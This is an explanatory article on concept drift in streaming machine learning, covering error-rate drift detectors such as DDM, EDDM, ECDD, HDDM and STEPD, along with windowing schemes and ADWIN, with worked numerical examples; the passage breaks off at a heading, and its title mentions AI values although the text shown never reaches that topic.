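# Concept drift in streaming machine learning: detection, adaptation and use for monitoring the concepts behind AI values

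## What concept drift is

Concept drift is a change over time in the statistical process that generates a machine-learning model's data. A model learns from past examples, and its predictions stay accurate only as long as new examples resemble the old ones. Most machine-learning theory assumes that every example comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. Email, card payments and sensor readings rarely fit this assumption. Fraudsters change their tactics, instruments age, customers lose interest in what they bought last year, and a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate. Researchers on concept drift study how to detect such changes and respond to them.

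### Data streams and prequential evaluation

Drift matters most where data keeps arriving. In *Learning from Data Streams*, Read and Žliobaitė (2022) define a data stream as a way of accessing data in which examples reach an algorithm one at a time, in order, with no known end. Each example has an input, such as the text of an email, and a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A working system has one stream of unlabelled inputs that need predictions and another of labelled examples that can be used for training. The labelled stream runs at least one step behind, because a prediction is only useful before the label is known.

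The learner is the model that makes the predictions and, in most designs, keeps training as labels come in. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a loop in which the learner predicts a label, the system measures the loss once the true label arrives, and the learner then updates or stays the same.

This loop doubles as a test. In prequential evaluation (short for "predictive sequential", and also known as test-then-train) the learner predicts the label of each new example before it trains on that example. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, credit the idea to a 1984 paper by Dawid and define the prequential error after i examples as the average loss so far:

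Pe(i) = (1/i) · [L(y₁, ŷ₁) + L(y₂, ŷ₂) + … + L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

Here y is the true label, ŷ is the prediction, and L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Cross-validation, the standard method for a fixed dataset, does not suit a stream because it assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution. It could train a model on Thursday's mail and test it on the previous Monday's.

The plain average of prequential error responds slowly to change because it weights old errors as heavily as new ones. If a learner errs on 30% of its first 1,000 examples and 5% of the next 1,000, its prequential error is 17.5%, more than three times its current error rate. The average would likewise obscure a sudden failure after a long run of good performance. Gama and colleagues therefore recommend discounting old errors, either by averaging over only recent examples or by multiplying the running sum by a fading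 factor α just below 1 at every step. With a fading factor, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.999 gives an average over roughly the last thousand examples without storing them.

### Real and virtual drift

In this literature, a "concept" is the joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs and labels, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each label goes with it. Concept drift is a change in P(X,Y) between times t₀ and t₁. Since P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X), drift can come from a change in either factor. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X) stays the same.

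Take a spam filter whose owner receives three kinds of message. The filter delivers personal notes and shop newsletters and blocks lottery offers.

| | Personal notes | Shop newsletters | Lottery offers | Error of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% of mail, none spam | 30% of mail, 10% spam | 20% of mail, all spam | 3% |
| After real drift | 50% of mail, none spam | 30% of mail, 90% spam | 20% of mail, all spam | 27% |
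| After virtual drift | 30% of mail, none spam | 60% of mail, 10% spam | 10% of mail, all spam | 6% |

In the real drift, the owner now regards nearly all newsletters as spam. The same messages arrive in the same proportions, so the inputs don't reveal the change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data. A filter that blocks newsletters would bring the error back to 3%. In the virtual drift, the shops are sending more mail before Christmas. The error doubles, but no better rule exists, because the owner still wants nine newsletters in ten.

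Virtual drift can still do harm, depending on the model. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, show that for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, virtual drift alone never makes it necessary to discard old training data, because a single model can do well both before and after the drift. For linear regression it may be necessary, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover. A shift in the inputs can therefore change the best line even when the curve stays the same.

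New kinds of input pose a separate problem. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" virtual drift, where the data concentrates on part of the familiar range, from "expansionary" virtual drift, where it spreads into a region with no earlier examples. If the spam filter's owner starts to get mail in Portuguese, the correct labels for that mail may always have been the same, but the filter has had no chance to learn them.

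Researchers define these terms in different ways. In their survey, Gama and colleagues list several older meanings of "virtual drift", including one that covers changes that move the decision boundary. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift as a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class. Suppose spam becomes twice as common, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. P(X|Y) has not changed, but by Bayes' rule an ambiguous message is now more likely to be spam, so P(Y|X) has. This is real drift under the more common definition, which uses P(Y|X), but not under Read and Žliobaitė's. The P(Y|X) definition also fits the question of whether a prediction rule is out of date.

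### How drift unfolds over time

The simplest temporal pattern is abrupt drift, in which one concept replaces another at a single moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic disrupting shopping habits. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate, and the new one appears more and more often. For example, a reader who has bought a house and begins to plan a holiday still returns to the property pages now and then. Incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport use on weekdays and at weekends.

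*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) puts the first three patterns into formulas. Write P_A for the old concept and P_B for the new one. Abrupt and gradual drift then share one equation,

P_t = (1 − s(t)) · P_A + s(t) · P_B

in which s(t) is the share of new-concept examples at time t. For abrupt drift s jumps from 0 to 1, and for gradual drift it climbs along an S-shaped curve. Incremental drift instead moves a parameter θ of the distribution at a steady speed v, so that θ(t) = θ₀ + v · (t − t₀). A thermometer makes the difference plain. Halfway through a gradual drift from correct readings to readings two degrees too high, half the readings are correct and half are two degrees off. Halfway through an incremental drift, every reading is one degree off.

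These categories are rough guides. Read and Žliobaitė point out that one could invent any number of drift types, and that the literature offers little evidence of which ones occur in practice. They also reject part of the usual list because they require drift to be unforeseeable, so they count the yearly return of summer heat as part of the concept. Much of this disagreement depends on what the inputs include. A learner that gets the date as an input can learn the seasonal pattern like any other regularity, but without the date, the relation between the remaining inputs and the label does change in spring and change back in autumn.

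### Drift as dependence between data and time

To say that the distribution "changes" leaves a technical gap. Two people may sample the same source over the same period at different rates, and one sample may contain examples from a brief disturbance while the other contains none. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, close the gap by treating time itself as random. Their "drift process" has two ingredients: a distribution P_T over the moments at which examples arrive, and for each moment t a distribution D_t of the data at that moment. To draw an example, one first draws a time T from P_T and then draws the data X from D_T. The process has drift if two independently drawn times T and S have a greater than zero chance of giving different distributions:

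P(D_T ≠ D_S) > 0

This definition implies that there is no drift exactly when X and T are statistically independent. If D_t is the same distribution D at practically every moment, the probability that an example arrives in a period W and falls into a set A is P_T(W) · D(A), so X and T are independent. Conversely, if X and T are independent, the share of examples that fall into any set A is the same in every period, however short, as in the whole stream. D_t can then differ from the overall distribution only on a set of moments in which, with probability one, no example arrives. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) first proved this result in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, for a slightly stricter notion of drift that coincides with the ordinary one when the data consists of numerical vectors.

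With labels, the theorem applies to the pair (X,Y). It also has a conditional version for real drift, which is absent exactly when Y is independent of T given X. Suppose half of the spam filter's stream comes before the owner's change of mind and half after. Newsletters make up 30% of the mail in both halves, so X is independent of T and there is no virtual drift. Newsletters that are spam make up 3% of the mail in the first half and 27% in the second, or 15% overall. If (X,Y) were independent of T, newsletter spam from the second half would make up 7.5% of all mail, but it makes up 13.5%. The probability that a newsletter is spam rises from 10% in the first half to 90% in the second, so Y depends on T given X, which is real drift.

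The theorem turns the search for drift into a test of independence, for which statisticians already have efficient methods. But it assumes that examples are independent of one another. Daily temperatures don't meet this assumption even in a stable climate, because tomorrow's temperature depends on today's. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) discusses the difficulty of defining drift for such data.

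### Origins in STAGGER and FLORA

The practical problem is older than this mathematics. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, introduced it with the example of a fox that hunts rabbits whose coats are brown in summer and white in winter. When a learner in the fox's position makes a wrong prediction, the error may be noise or a sign that the concept has begun to drift.

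Their program, STAGGER, describes a concept by many features, each with two weights. The first is the feature's frequency among positive examples divided by its frequency among negative ones, and the second is the same ratio for the feature's absence. If 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones are red, being red multiplies the odds that an example is positive by 3, and not being red multiplies them by 7/9. STAGGER updates these weights after every example, and after a mistake it tries combinations of features.

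Schlimmer and Granger tested STAGGER on simple objects under three successive definitions of one concept: small and red, then green or circular, then medium or large. Accuracy fell immediately after each change and then recovered. Recovery took considerably longer when they gave the program more than four times as much training on each definition. They had expected this from experiments on animal learning. It happens because STAGGER keeps running counts of past evidence, and a long history outweighs the first signs of change.

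A decade later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced drift to context missing from the inputs. For example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, so its meaning will appear unstable in data that doesn't include location. Their FLORA programs train only on a window of recent examples and treat a sharp drop in accuracy as a sign that the context has changed. One version, FLORA3, also stores old descriptions of the concept and tries them again after a suspected change, which suits recurring drift.

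Widmer and Kubat also drew on theoretical work about the limits of all such methods. No learner can follow a concept that flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after each example. Helmbold and Long, whose results they summarise, studied slow, continual drift. They found an algorithm that keeps the probability of error below ε as long as the fraction of examples on which successive concepts disagree is at most a constant times ε²/(d · ln(1/ε)), where d measures how complex the concepts can be. Halving the permitted error cuts the tolerable drift to less than a quarter of its previous value.

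### Ways of adapting and reasons for watching

Later researchers sorted adaptive learners by what triggers the adaptation. A "passive" learner updates a little with every example, whether or not anything has changed. An "active" learner resets or retrains when a detector, a procedure that monitors some signal, raises an alarm. Many systems combine the two, making small updates continuously and starting afresh after an alarm. In Khan and Sadaoui's comparison, continuous updating handles slow drift well but takes a lot of computing time, while adapting after an alarm takes less. Adapting this way depends on the detector's accuracy, because a missed drift leaves an outdated model in use and a false alarm can discard a good one.

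How much a missed drift matters depends on the purpose of the system. Often the aim is to keep predictions accurate, in which case only changes that affect the predictive decision require adaptation, according to the survey by Gama and colleagues. Read and Žliobaitė go further, arguing that researchers overemphasize accurate drift detection even when the actual task is classification. Other systems are meant to inform a person. An engineer running a factory line needs to know about a failing sensor or a production fault whether or not any model's accuracy has suffered, and will want to know when the change began, how large it is and which products it affects.

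A signal that serves the first aim can fail the second. In the virtual drift before Christmas, the spam filter's error doubled although the best rule had not changed, so an alarm based on error would prompt retraining that gains nothing. Error can also stay the same when the best rule changes. Suppose newsletters go from 10% to 90% spam while their share of the mail falls from 30% to one message in thirty, with personal notes and lottery offers making up the difference. The filter's error is still 3%, although the owner's judgement of newsletters has reversed. Hinder and colleagues conclude in their 2023 survey that loss-based detection is generally unsuitable for monitoring, because a model's loss is only loosely connected to drift. They recommend examining the data distribution directly. Detecting a reversal like the owner's requires including the labels in that distribution.

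## Detectors that watch the error rate

Detectors that monitor a learner's mistakes form the largest category of drift detectors, according to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). They need only one number per example, 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. They use nothing from inside the learner, so the same detector can work with any model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. The methods differ mainly in how they decide that errors have become too frequent to be due to chance.

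### Why a rise in error can signal real drift

Suppose a learner applies a fixed rule h, so that it predicts h(x) for the input x. Its error rate is a sum over all possible inputs:

error = Σ P(x) · P(Y ≠ h(x) | x)

The first factor is the share of each input in the stream, and the second is the chance that the rule gets that input wrong. If the rule and the mix of inputs stay the same, the error rate can change only if P(Y|X) changes, which is real drift.

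A learner that keeps training also changes its rule, but more training on an unchanged concept should lower the error. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), take this premise from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which relates a model's error to the number of examples it has seen. They conclude that a significant increase in error suggests that the distribution has changed and the model no longer fits it.

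It is difficult to decide which rises in the error rate are significant. A learner with a 10% error rate makes 10 mistakes per 100 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so a run of 100 examples with 13 mistakes is unremarkable. A detector that reacts to every such run will raise many false alarms, meaning alarms when no drift has occurred. A less sensitive detector will have a longer detection delay, which is the number of examples between the start of a drift and the alarm.

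### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The oldest of these methods, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page and predates research on concept drift. It adds up the errors in excess of the normal rate. In the version that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, analyse, the sum after example t is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − δ)

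Here e_t is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

Take a normal error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 0.01. Each mistake adds 0.89 to the sum, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.11. As long as the error rate is 10%, the sum loses 0.01 per example on average and keeps returning to zero. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the sum gains 0.19 per example. The approximate delay is therefore

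delay ≈ h / (Δe − δ)

where Δe is the jump in the error rate. With h = 25, this gives 25/0.19, or about 130 examples. The formula assumes that the error stays high for that long, which may not be true of a learner that adapts quickly.

The threshold h controls the balance between delay and false alarms. Lowering h to 8 cuts the delay to about 42 examples, and raising it to 50 lengthens the delay to about 260. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, but Minato and colleagues note that the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially with it. A moderately longer delay can therefore make false alarms much rarer. The detector tends to ignore rises in error smaller than the tolerance δ, because the sum still falls on average. It is also slow to detect rises only slightly above δ. For a rise of 0.02, the expected delay at h = 25 is 2,500 examples.

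The Page-Hinkley test, which Hinkley developed from Page's work, lets the sum go below zero and measures how far it has risen from its lowest point so far. With the same p₀, this gives exactly the same number as CUSUM. *Mining Massive E-Health Data Streams for IoMT Enabled Healthcare Systems* (Toor, Usman and colleagues, 2020) describes a form that replaces p₀ with the average of all values so far, so users don't need to know the normal error rate in advance. After a drift, this average also starts to rise, which makes the sum grow slightly more slowly. The effect is smaller when the stable period before the drift is longer.

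### DDM and its two levels

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, is the detector that Gama and colleagues introduced in their 2004 paper. It treats the number of mistakes as a binomial variable, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. After i examples, it computes the share of mistakes so far, p_i, and the standard deviation of that share:

s_i = √(p_i · (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM also records the values of p and s at the moment when p_i + s_i was at its lowest. These are p_min and s_min, and they describe the learner at its best. After each new example, DDM compares the present with this record:

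- warning level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- alarm level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

According to *Learning under Concept Drift*, DDM was the first algorithm to define both a warning level and a drift level. When the error rate reaches the warning level, DDM starts storing examples. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, DDM trains a replacement model on only those examples, which probably belong to the new concept because a drift usually begins some time before it is detected. If the error rate falls again before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

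Consider a learner whose error rate is 10% for 1,000 examples and then jumps to 30%. At the end of the stable period, s_min = √(0.1 · 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095. The warning level is therefore 0.1 + 2 · 0.0095 = 0.119, and the alarm level is 0.1 + 3 · 0.0095 = 0.128. After m examples of the new concept, the learner has made on average 100 + 0.3m mistakes in 1,000 + m examples, so

p = (100 + 0.3m) / (1,000 + m)

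For m = 100, this gives p = 130/1,100 = 0.1182 and s = 0.0097. Their sum is 0.1279, which is just below the alarm level of 0.1285 and passes it at m = 104. The table repeats the calculation for a stable period ten times as long.

| Stable examples | s_min | Warning level | Alarm level | Expected delay to warning | Expected delay to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.119 | 0.128 | about 50 examples | about 100 examples |
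| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.106 | 0.109 | about 150 examples | about 300 examples |

These figures use the average number of mistakes, and in a real stream the delay would vary around them.

It may seem odd that DDM is slower in the second case, where the alarm level is closer to 10%. The reason is that p is an average over the whole history. Multiplying the length n of the stable period by ten brings the alarm level closer by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but it makes each new example count for only a tenth as much. On balance the delay grows by a factor of about 3.2. For an alarm, p has to rise by roughly 2 · s_min, since s itself contributes the third standard deviation, so as long as the delay is short compared with n,

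delay ≈ 2 · √(p_min · (1 − p_min) · n) / Δe

For the jump from 10% to 30% this comes to 3√n, or about 950 examples after a stable period of 100,000. The same effect slowed STAGGER's recovery after long training. CUSUM with a fixed p₀ doesn't have this problem, because its sum returns to zero and earlier successes don't accumulate.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three learners on eight artificial datasets, each with 1,000 examples per concept. In one of them, SINE1, the points above and below a curve swap labels when the concept changes. A neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a simpler linear model, improved only from 12.6% to 11.5%, and on three other datasets it did slightly worse with DDM. Such tests favour DDM because the stable periods are short and swapping the labels makes an accurate model wrong on nearly every example.

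The same paper tests DDM on two real datasets. On electricity prices from New South Wales, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day of the data, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. DDM matched the best of 134 training periods that Gama and colleagues compared on the test data. The second dataset was census data collected at a single time, so the concept should be stable, and DDM raised no alarm. This is encouraging, but one dataset is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

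### What later detectors changed

Many later detectors are based on DDM. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of detectors that track a model's performance, lists versions for time-series forecasting and for classifiers that run in parallel. Five later detectors address more general faults.

#### EDDM

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM, 2006) is meant to catch gradual drift, which DDM tends to miss. It tracks the distance between consecutive mistakes, measured as a number of examples. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM computes the average distance d and its standard deviation s_d, and records the highest value of d + 2 · s_d so far. It gives a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%.

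These percentages don't depend on how much data the detector has seen, which makes EDDM sensitive to noise. At a 10% error rate, the distances between mistakes average 10, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. After 100 mistakes, the average distance has a standard error of about 0.95, nearly a tenth of its value, so chance alone can easily push the statistic below the alarm level.

EDDM also takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period. For the jump in error rate from 10% to 30%, the method used above for DDM gives EDDM a delay of roughly 110 examples after 1,000 stable ones and roughly 1,100 after 10,000. This agrees with Khan and Sadaoui, who prefer EDDM for changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones.

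#### RDDM

The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM, 2017) addresses the problem of long histories. Toor and colleagues explain that DDM reacts late when a concept has lasted a long time and can also stay at the warning level too long. RDDM keeps DDM's statistics but recalculates them from a smaller number of recent examples once a concept becomes very long. By default, it does this after 40,000 examples, using the latest 7,000. It also turns a warning into an alarm if the warning lasts for 1,400 examples.

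RDDM's default levels are also lower, at 1.773 standard deviations for a warning and 2.258 for an alarm. In the running example, DDM would need about 600 examples to raise an alarm after a stable period of 40,000. RDDM would need about 380 just before the recalculation and about 160 just after it. RDDM is faster partly because of its lower alarm level, which also makes false alarms more likely.

#### ECDD

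Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, tried to fix a different problem, which is that most detectors don't let users control how often they raise false alarms. Without knowing that rate, a user can't tell whether five changes detected in 500 examples are real. For instance, Ross and colleagues found that the same settings made a rival detector raise one false alarm per 600 examples on one dataset and one per 285 on another.

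Their detector, ECDD, compares two estimates of the error rate. One is the plain average p̂ of all errors so far, which changes slowly. The other is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which discounts old errors with a fading factor of 1 − λ and so changes quickly:

Z_t = (1 − λ) · Z_{t−1} + λ · e_t

With the λ of 0.2 that Ross and colleagues recommend, Z_t covers roughly the last five examples. ECDD raises an alarm when Z_t exceeds p̂ by more than L standard deviations of Z, and gives a warning at half that distance. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find which L produces a given false-alarm rate at each error rate, then fitted a formula to the results. ECDD uses this formula to update L as p̂ changes, which keeps the expected rate of false alarms constant.

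For an error rate of 10% and a target of one false alarm per 400 examples, the formula gives an L of about 3.4. The standard deviation of Z is 0.1, so the alarm level is about 0.44. If the average starts at 0.1, three mistakes in a row push it past that level. The standard deviation of Z doesn't shrink as the history grows, so ECDD still detects drift quickly after a long stable period. But at this setting, a user should expect about 25 false alarms in 10,000 drift-free examples.

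The best target for the false alarm rate depends on how often the concept changes. Ross and colleagues simulated streams with a single change and reset the learner after every alarm. When the change came after 50 examples, a linear classifier on one dataset reached 63% accuracy with a target of one false alarm per 100 examples and 59% with a target of one per 600. When the change came after 200 examples, the lower false alarm rate gave equal or slightly better accuracy, because each false alarm discarded a good model.

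#### HDDM

DDM's levels rely on the normal distribution, which approximates the binomial poorly when mistakes are few. HDDM instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values within a fixed range. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds* (Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues, 2015) presents one version with ordinary averages for abrupt changes and one with weighted averages for gradual changes.

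The ordinary version compares the average error before and after a cut in the stream. An earlier paper, *Learning with Online Drift Detection*, describes how to do this with a single cut point and a fixed number of counters, so that the detector doesn't have to store the stream. If the two parts contain n and m examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a difference of at least

ε = √(½ · (1/n + 1/m) · ln(1/α))

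has a probability of at most α when the error has not risen. In the supplemental material, Frías-Blanco and colleagues prove that the chance of a false detection in any one test is at most α. The default α in scikit-multiflow, a Python library for stream learning, is 0.001 for an alarm and 0.005 for a warning.

If the cut falls exactly where the error jumps from 10% to 30%, the difference of 0.2 passes the alarm level after about 95 new examples when n is 1,000, and after about 87 when n is 10,000. A long history helps slightly here, because the old examples no longer dilute the new ones. But Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest, so it requires more evidence than necessary when the learner is accurate.

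#### STEPD

Nishida and Yamauchi (2007), in *Detecting concept drift using statistical testing*, wanted to detect drift from a small number of examples. Their detector, STEPD, compares accuracy in a short recent window with accuracy over all earlier examples since the last reset. It uses a standard test for whether two proportions are equal, which the drift-detection library Menelaus implements as

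T = (|a_past − a_recent| − ½k) / √(a_all · (1 − a_all) · k), with k = 1/n_past + 1/n_recent

Here a stands for accuracy, n for the number of examples, and a_all for the accuracy over both periods together. STEPD tests only for falls in accuracy. It gives a warning if the probability of getting a T at least this large by chance is below 0.05, and an alarm if it is below 0.003.

Suppose the recent window holds 30 examples and the learner got 10% of the previous 1,000 wrong. Seven or eight mistakes produce a warning, and nine produce an alarm. If there were 10,000 stable examples before the window instead of 1,000, the alarm would still take nine mistakes, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the short window. A learner with a 30% error rate makes nine mistakes in 30 examples on average. A learner that still has a 10% error rate makes nine or more in about one window in 500.

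The short window makes STEPD fast but worse at detecting small changes, because a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% adds only about one mistake per 30 examples. The test is also approximate when counts are low. Khan and Sadaoui describe a variant that uses Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, when either window contains fewer than five mistakes or fewer than five correct predictions. Even so, STEPD was among the three best detectors in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*.

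### What these detectors assume

All these methods need the true label soon after each prediction. Ross and colleagues assume it arrives immediately. If labels arrive 5,000 examples late, every alarm is delayed by 5,000 examples, however good the statistical test is.

The formulas also assume that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, but mistakes often come in clusters. If a forecasting model misjudges a storm at noon, it will probably misjudge it again at one o'clock. Suppose the correlation between successive errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of the average error is then three times what the binomial formula gives, so a rise of three standard deviations by DDM's formula is actually 1.7. False alarms become much more common as a result.

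The third assumption is that the error rate changes when the concept does, and only then. The spam filter example showed exceptions in both directions, but in those cases the mix of mail changed. A real drift can also leave the error rate unchanged when the mix of inputs stays the same. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) notes that DDM misses a real drift unless the sum of false positives and false negatives changes. For example, a factory might use a camera system that passes clean and scratched parts and rejects discoloured ones, with a laboratory later testing every part. Then the factory changes its metal supplier.

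| Per 1,000 parts | 700 clean, passed | 100 scratched, passed | 200 discoloured, rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 faulty | 10 faulty | 60 sound | 9% |
| After | 20 faulty | 60 faulty | 10 sound | 9% |

The mix of parts is the same, but P(Y|X) has changed for two of the three kinds. The best rule has also changed, because rejecting scratched parts would now lower the error rate to 7%. The detectors above have no change in the error rate to detect, because the total number of mistakes is still 90.

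Drift can leave the error rate unchanged. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this but set such cases aside as very rare and not urgent, since classification performance doesn't suffer. The drift is still a problem for the factory, because the number of faulty parts that pass inspection has risen from 30 to 80. Their argument holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. When they aren't, it is better to monitor each kind separately. PerfSim, another method that the 2017 paper describes, similarly compares all four counts of correct and incorrect decisions over time.

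The error rate can also stay level early in a drift that later raises it. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example in which the error rate is stable but the distribution of the model's prediction uncertainty has already shifted.

Retraining could not reduce the spam filter's error when virtual drift doubled it before Christmas, but it can help when virtual drift brings unfamiliar inputs. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of mild days and 30% of freezing days, which were rare in its training data. If freezing days make up 10% of autumn and 60% of winter, its error rate rises from 7.5% to 20%, although the relation between the measurements and the weather has not changed. An alarm would be useful here because the model needs to learn about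 freezing days. But DDM responds to an alarm by training a new model only on the examples since the warning, which would discard autumn data that is still correct and that the model will need when mild weather returns.

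## Choosing which past data to compare and learn from

DDM averages errors over everything since its last reset, while STEPD looks for a change in the last 30 examples. Much of the difference in their behaviour comes from this choice of data. A window is the set of past examples that a system uses to compare periods or train a model. Gama and colleagues distinguish these two uses. Detection usually compares an older window with a newer one, while a training window contains the examples the model learns from. The two kinds of window can differ in length, but the same trade-off applies to both.

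### Short and long windows

The simplest scheme keeps the latest w examples and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Suppose a system uses such a window to estimate an error rate that stays at 10% for a long time and then jumps to 30%.

| Window length | Standard deviation of the estimate before the jump | Expected estimate 50 examples after the jump | Expected estimate 500 examples after the jump |
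|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 30% | 30% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 12% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 10.2% | 12% |

The shortest window's estimate adjusts to the jump immediately, but it often strays to 6% or 14% even without drift. The longest window gives a steady estimate that has barely moved 500 examples after the jump.

Widmer and Kubat describe the same conflict for training. A narrow window holds too few examples for a stable description of the concept, while a wide one slows the reaction to drift. The best width depends on how large the drift is and how much the learner already knows, and both change during learning.

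Helmbold and Long proved that when drift is slow and continual, a fixed window is enough if its length is proportional to (d/ε) · ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted probability of error and d again measures how complex the concepts can be. Reducing ε from 10% to 5% makes the required window about 2.6 times as long. Widmer and Kubat considered such windows too large for many practical uses, which is one reason they looked for a way to adjust the length during learning.

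### Fading weights

A window drops an example all at once. A fading factor α, like the one used in prequential error, can instead reduce a training example's weight gradually, to αʲ after j steps. Gama and colleagues write this weight as exp(−λj), which is equivalent when α = exp(−λ).

A fading average with α = 0.999 has the same chance variation as a plain average over a window of the most recent (1 + α)/(1 − α), or about 2,000, examples. When the concept changes suddenly, the fading average reacts sooner but takes longer to adapt fully. After 500 new examples, the new concept has 39% of the weight in the fading average and 25% in the window. After 2,000, it has 86% in the fading average and all of it in the window.

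According to Khan and Sadaoui, the detector MDDM both slides a window over the prediction results and gives the more recent ones greater weight. It raises an alarm when the weighted average moves too far from its best value so far.

All these schemes treat recent data as the most relevant. Gama and colleagues point out that this can be wrong when the data is noisy or when old concepts return. For example, a weather model that learns from a three-month window has no data from last winter when the next one starts.

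### FLORA2's window rule

FLORA2, another of Widmer and Kubat's programs, changes the length of its window as it learns, based on its recent accuracy and the complexity of its current description of the concept. It measures complexity by coverage, the number of positive examples the description covers divided by the number of conditions in it. A description with 4 conditions that covers 40 positive examples has a coverage of 10. If the concept changes and the program needs 20 conditions to cover the same number, coverage falls to 2.

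The rule works as follows:

- If coverage is low, or accuracy is low and falling, FLORA2 suspects drift and cuts the window by 20%.
- If coverage and accuracy are high, it keeps the window the same length.
- If coverage is extremely high and accuracy is also high, it shrinks the window by one example at a time, since it can afford to store less.
- Otherwise, it lets the window grow.

Suspecting drift on five examples in a row cuts the window to about a third of its size. The user has to set thresholds for low coverage, high coverage and acceptable accuracy, and the right settings depend on the task. The rule also has no guaranteed limit on how often it will cut the window by mistake.

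### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", replaces these settings with a statistical test. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how quickly their data would change. The method accepts any stream of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a learner's errors. After each new number, it takes these steps:

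1. Add the number to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part in every possible way, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by at least a threshold ε_cut at some split, drop the older part and repeat step 2.

ADWIN signals drift when it cuts older data from its window. If no split reaches the threshold, the window keeps growing, so in a long stable period ADWIN uses all the data. The average of the remaining window estimates the current error rate, and a learner can retrain on the examples in that window. Some decision trees and forests include ADWIN for this purpose.

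#### The threshold

For an older part of n₀ examples and a newer part of n₁, with n = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4n/δ) ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The confidence parameter δ limits the risk of a false alarm, and m measures how much evidence the split provides. Its value depends mostly on the size of the smaller part, so with 10,000 old examples and 100 new ones, m is about 99.

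The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which HDDM also uses. If nothing has changed, the chance that the two averages differ by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2mε²). At the threshold, this bound equals δ/(2n). There are n − 1 possible splits, so the chance that any of them causes a false cut is below δ.

If each half of the window holds 500 examples and δ = 0.002, then m = 250 and 4n/δ = 2,000,000. The natural logarithm of 2,000,000 is 14.5, so ε_cut = √(14.5/500) = 0.17. If the older half contains 50 mistakes, the newer half must contain at least 136 to trigger a cut at this split.

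Bifet and Gavaldà call m the harmonic mean of n₀ and n₁, although the true harmonic mean is twice as large. The survey by Gama and colleagues uses the true harmonic mean in the same formula, which would lower the threshold in this example to 0.12. With that threshold, Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees that the total risk stays below δ.

#### The guarantees

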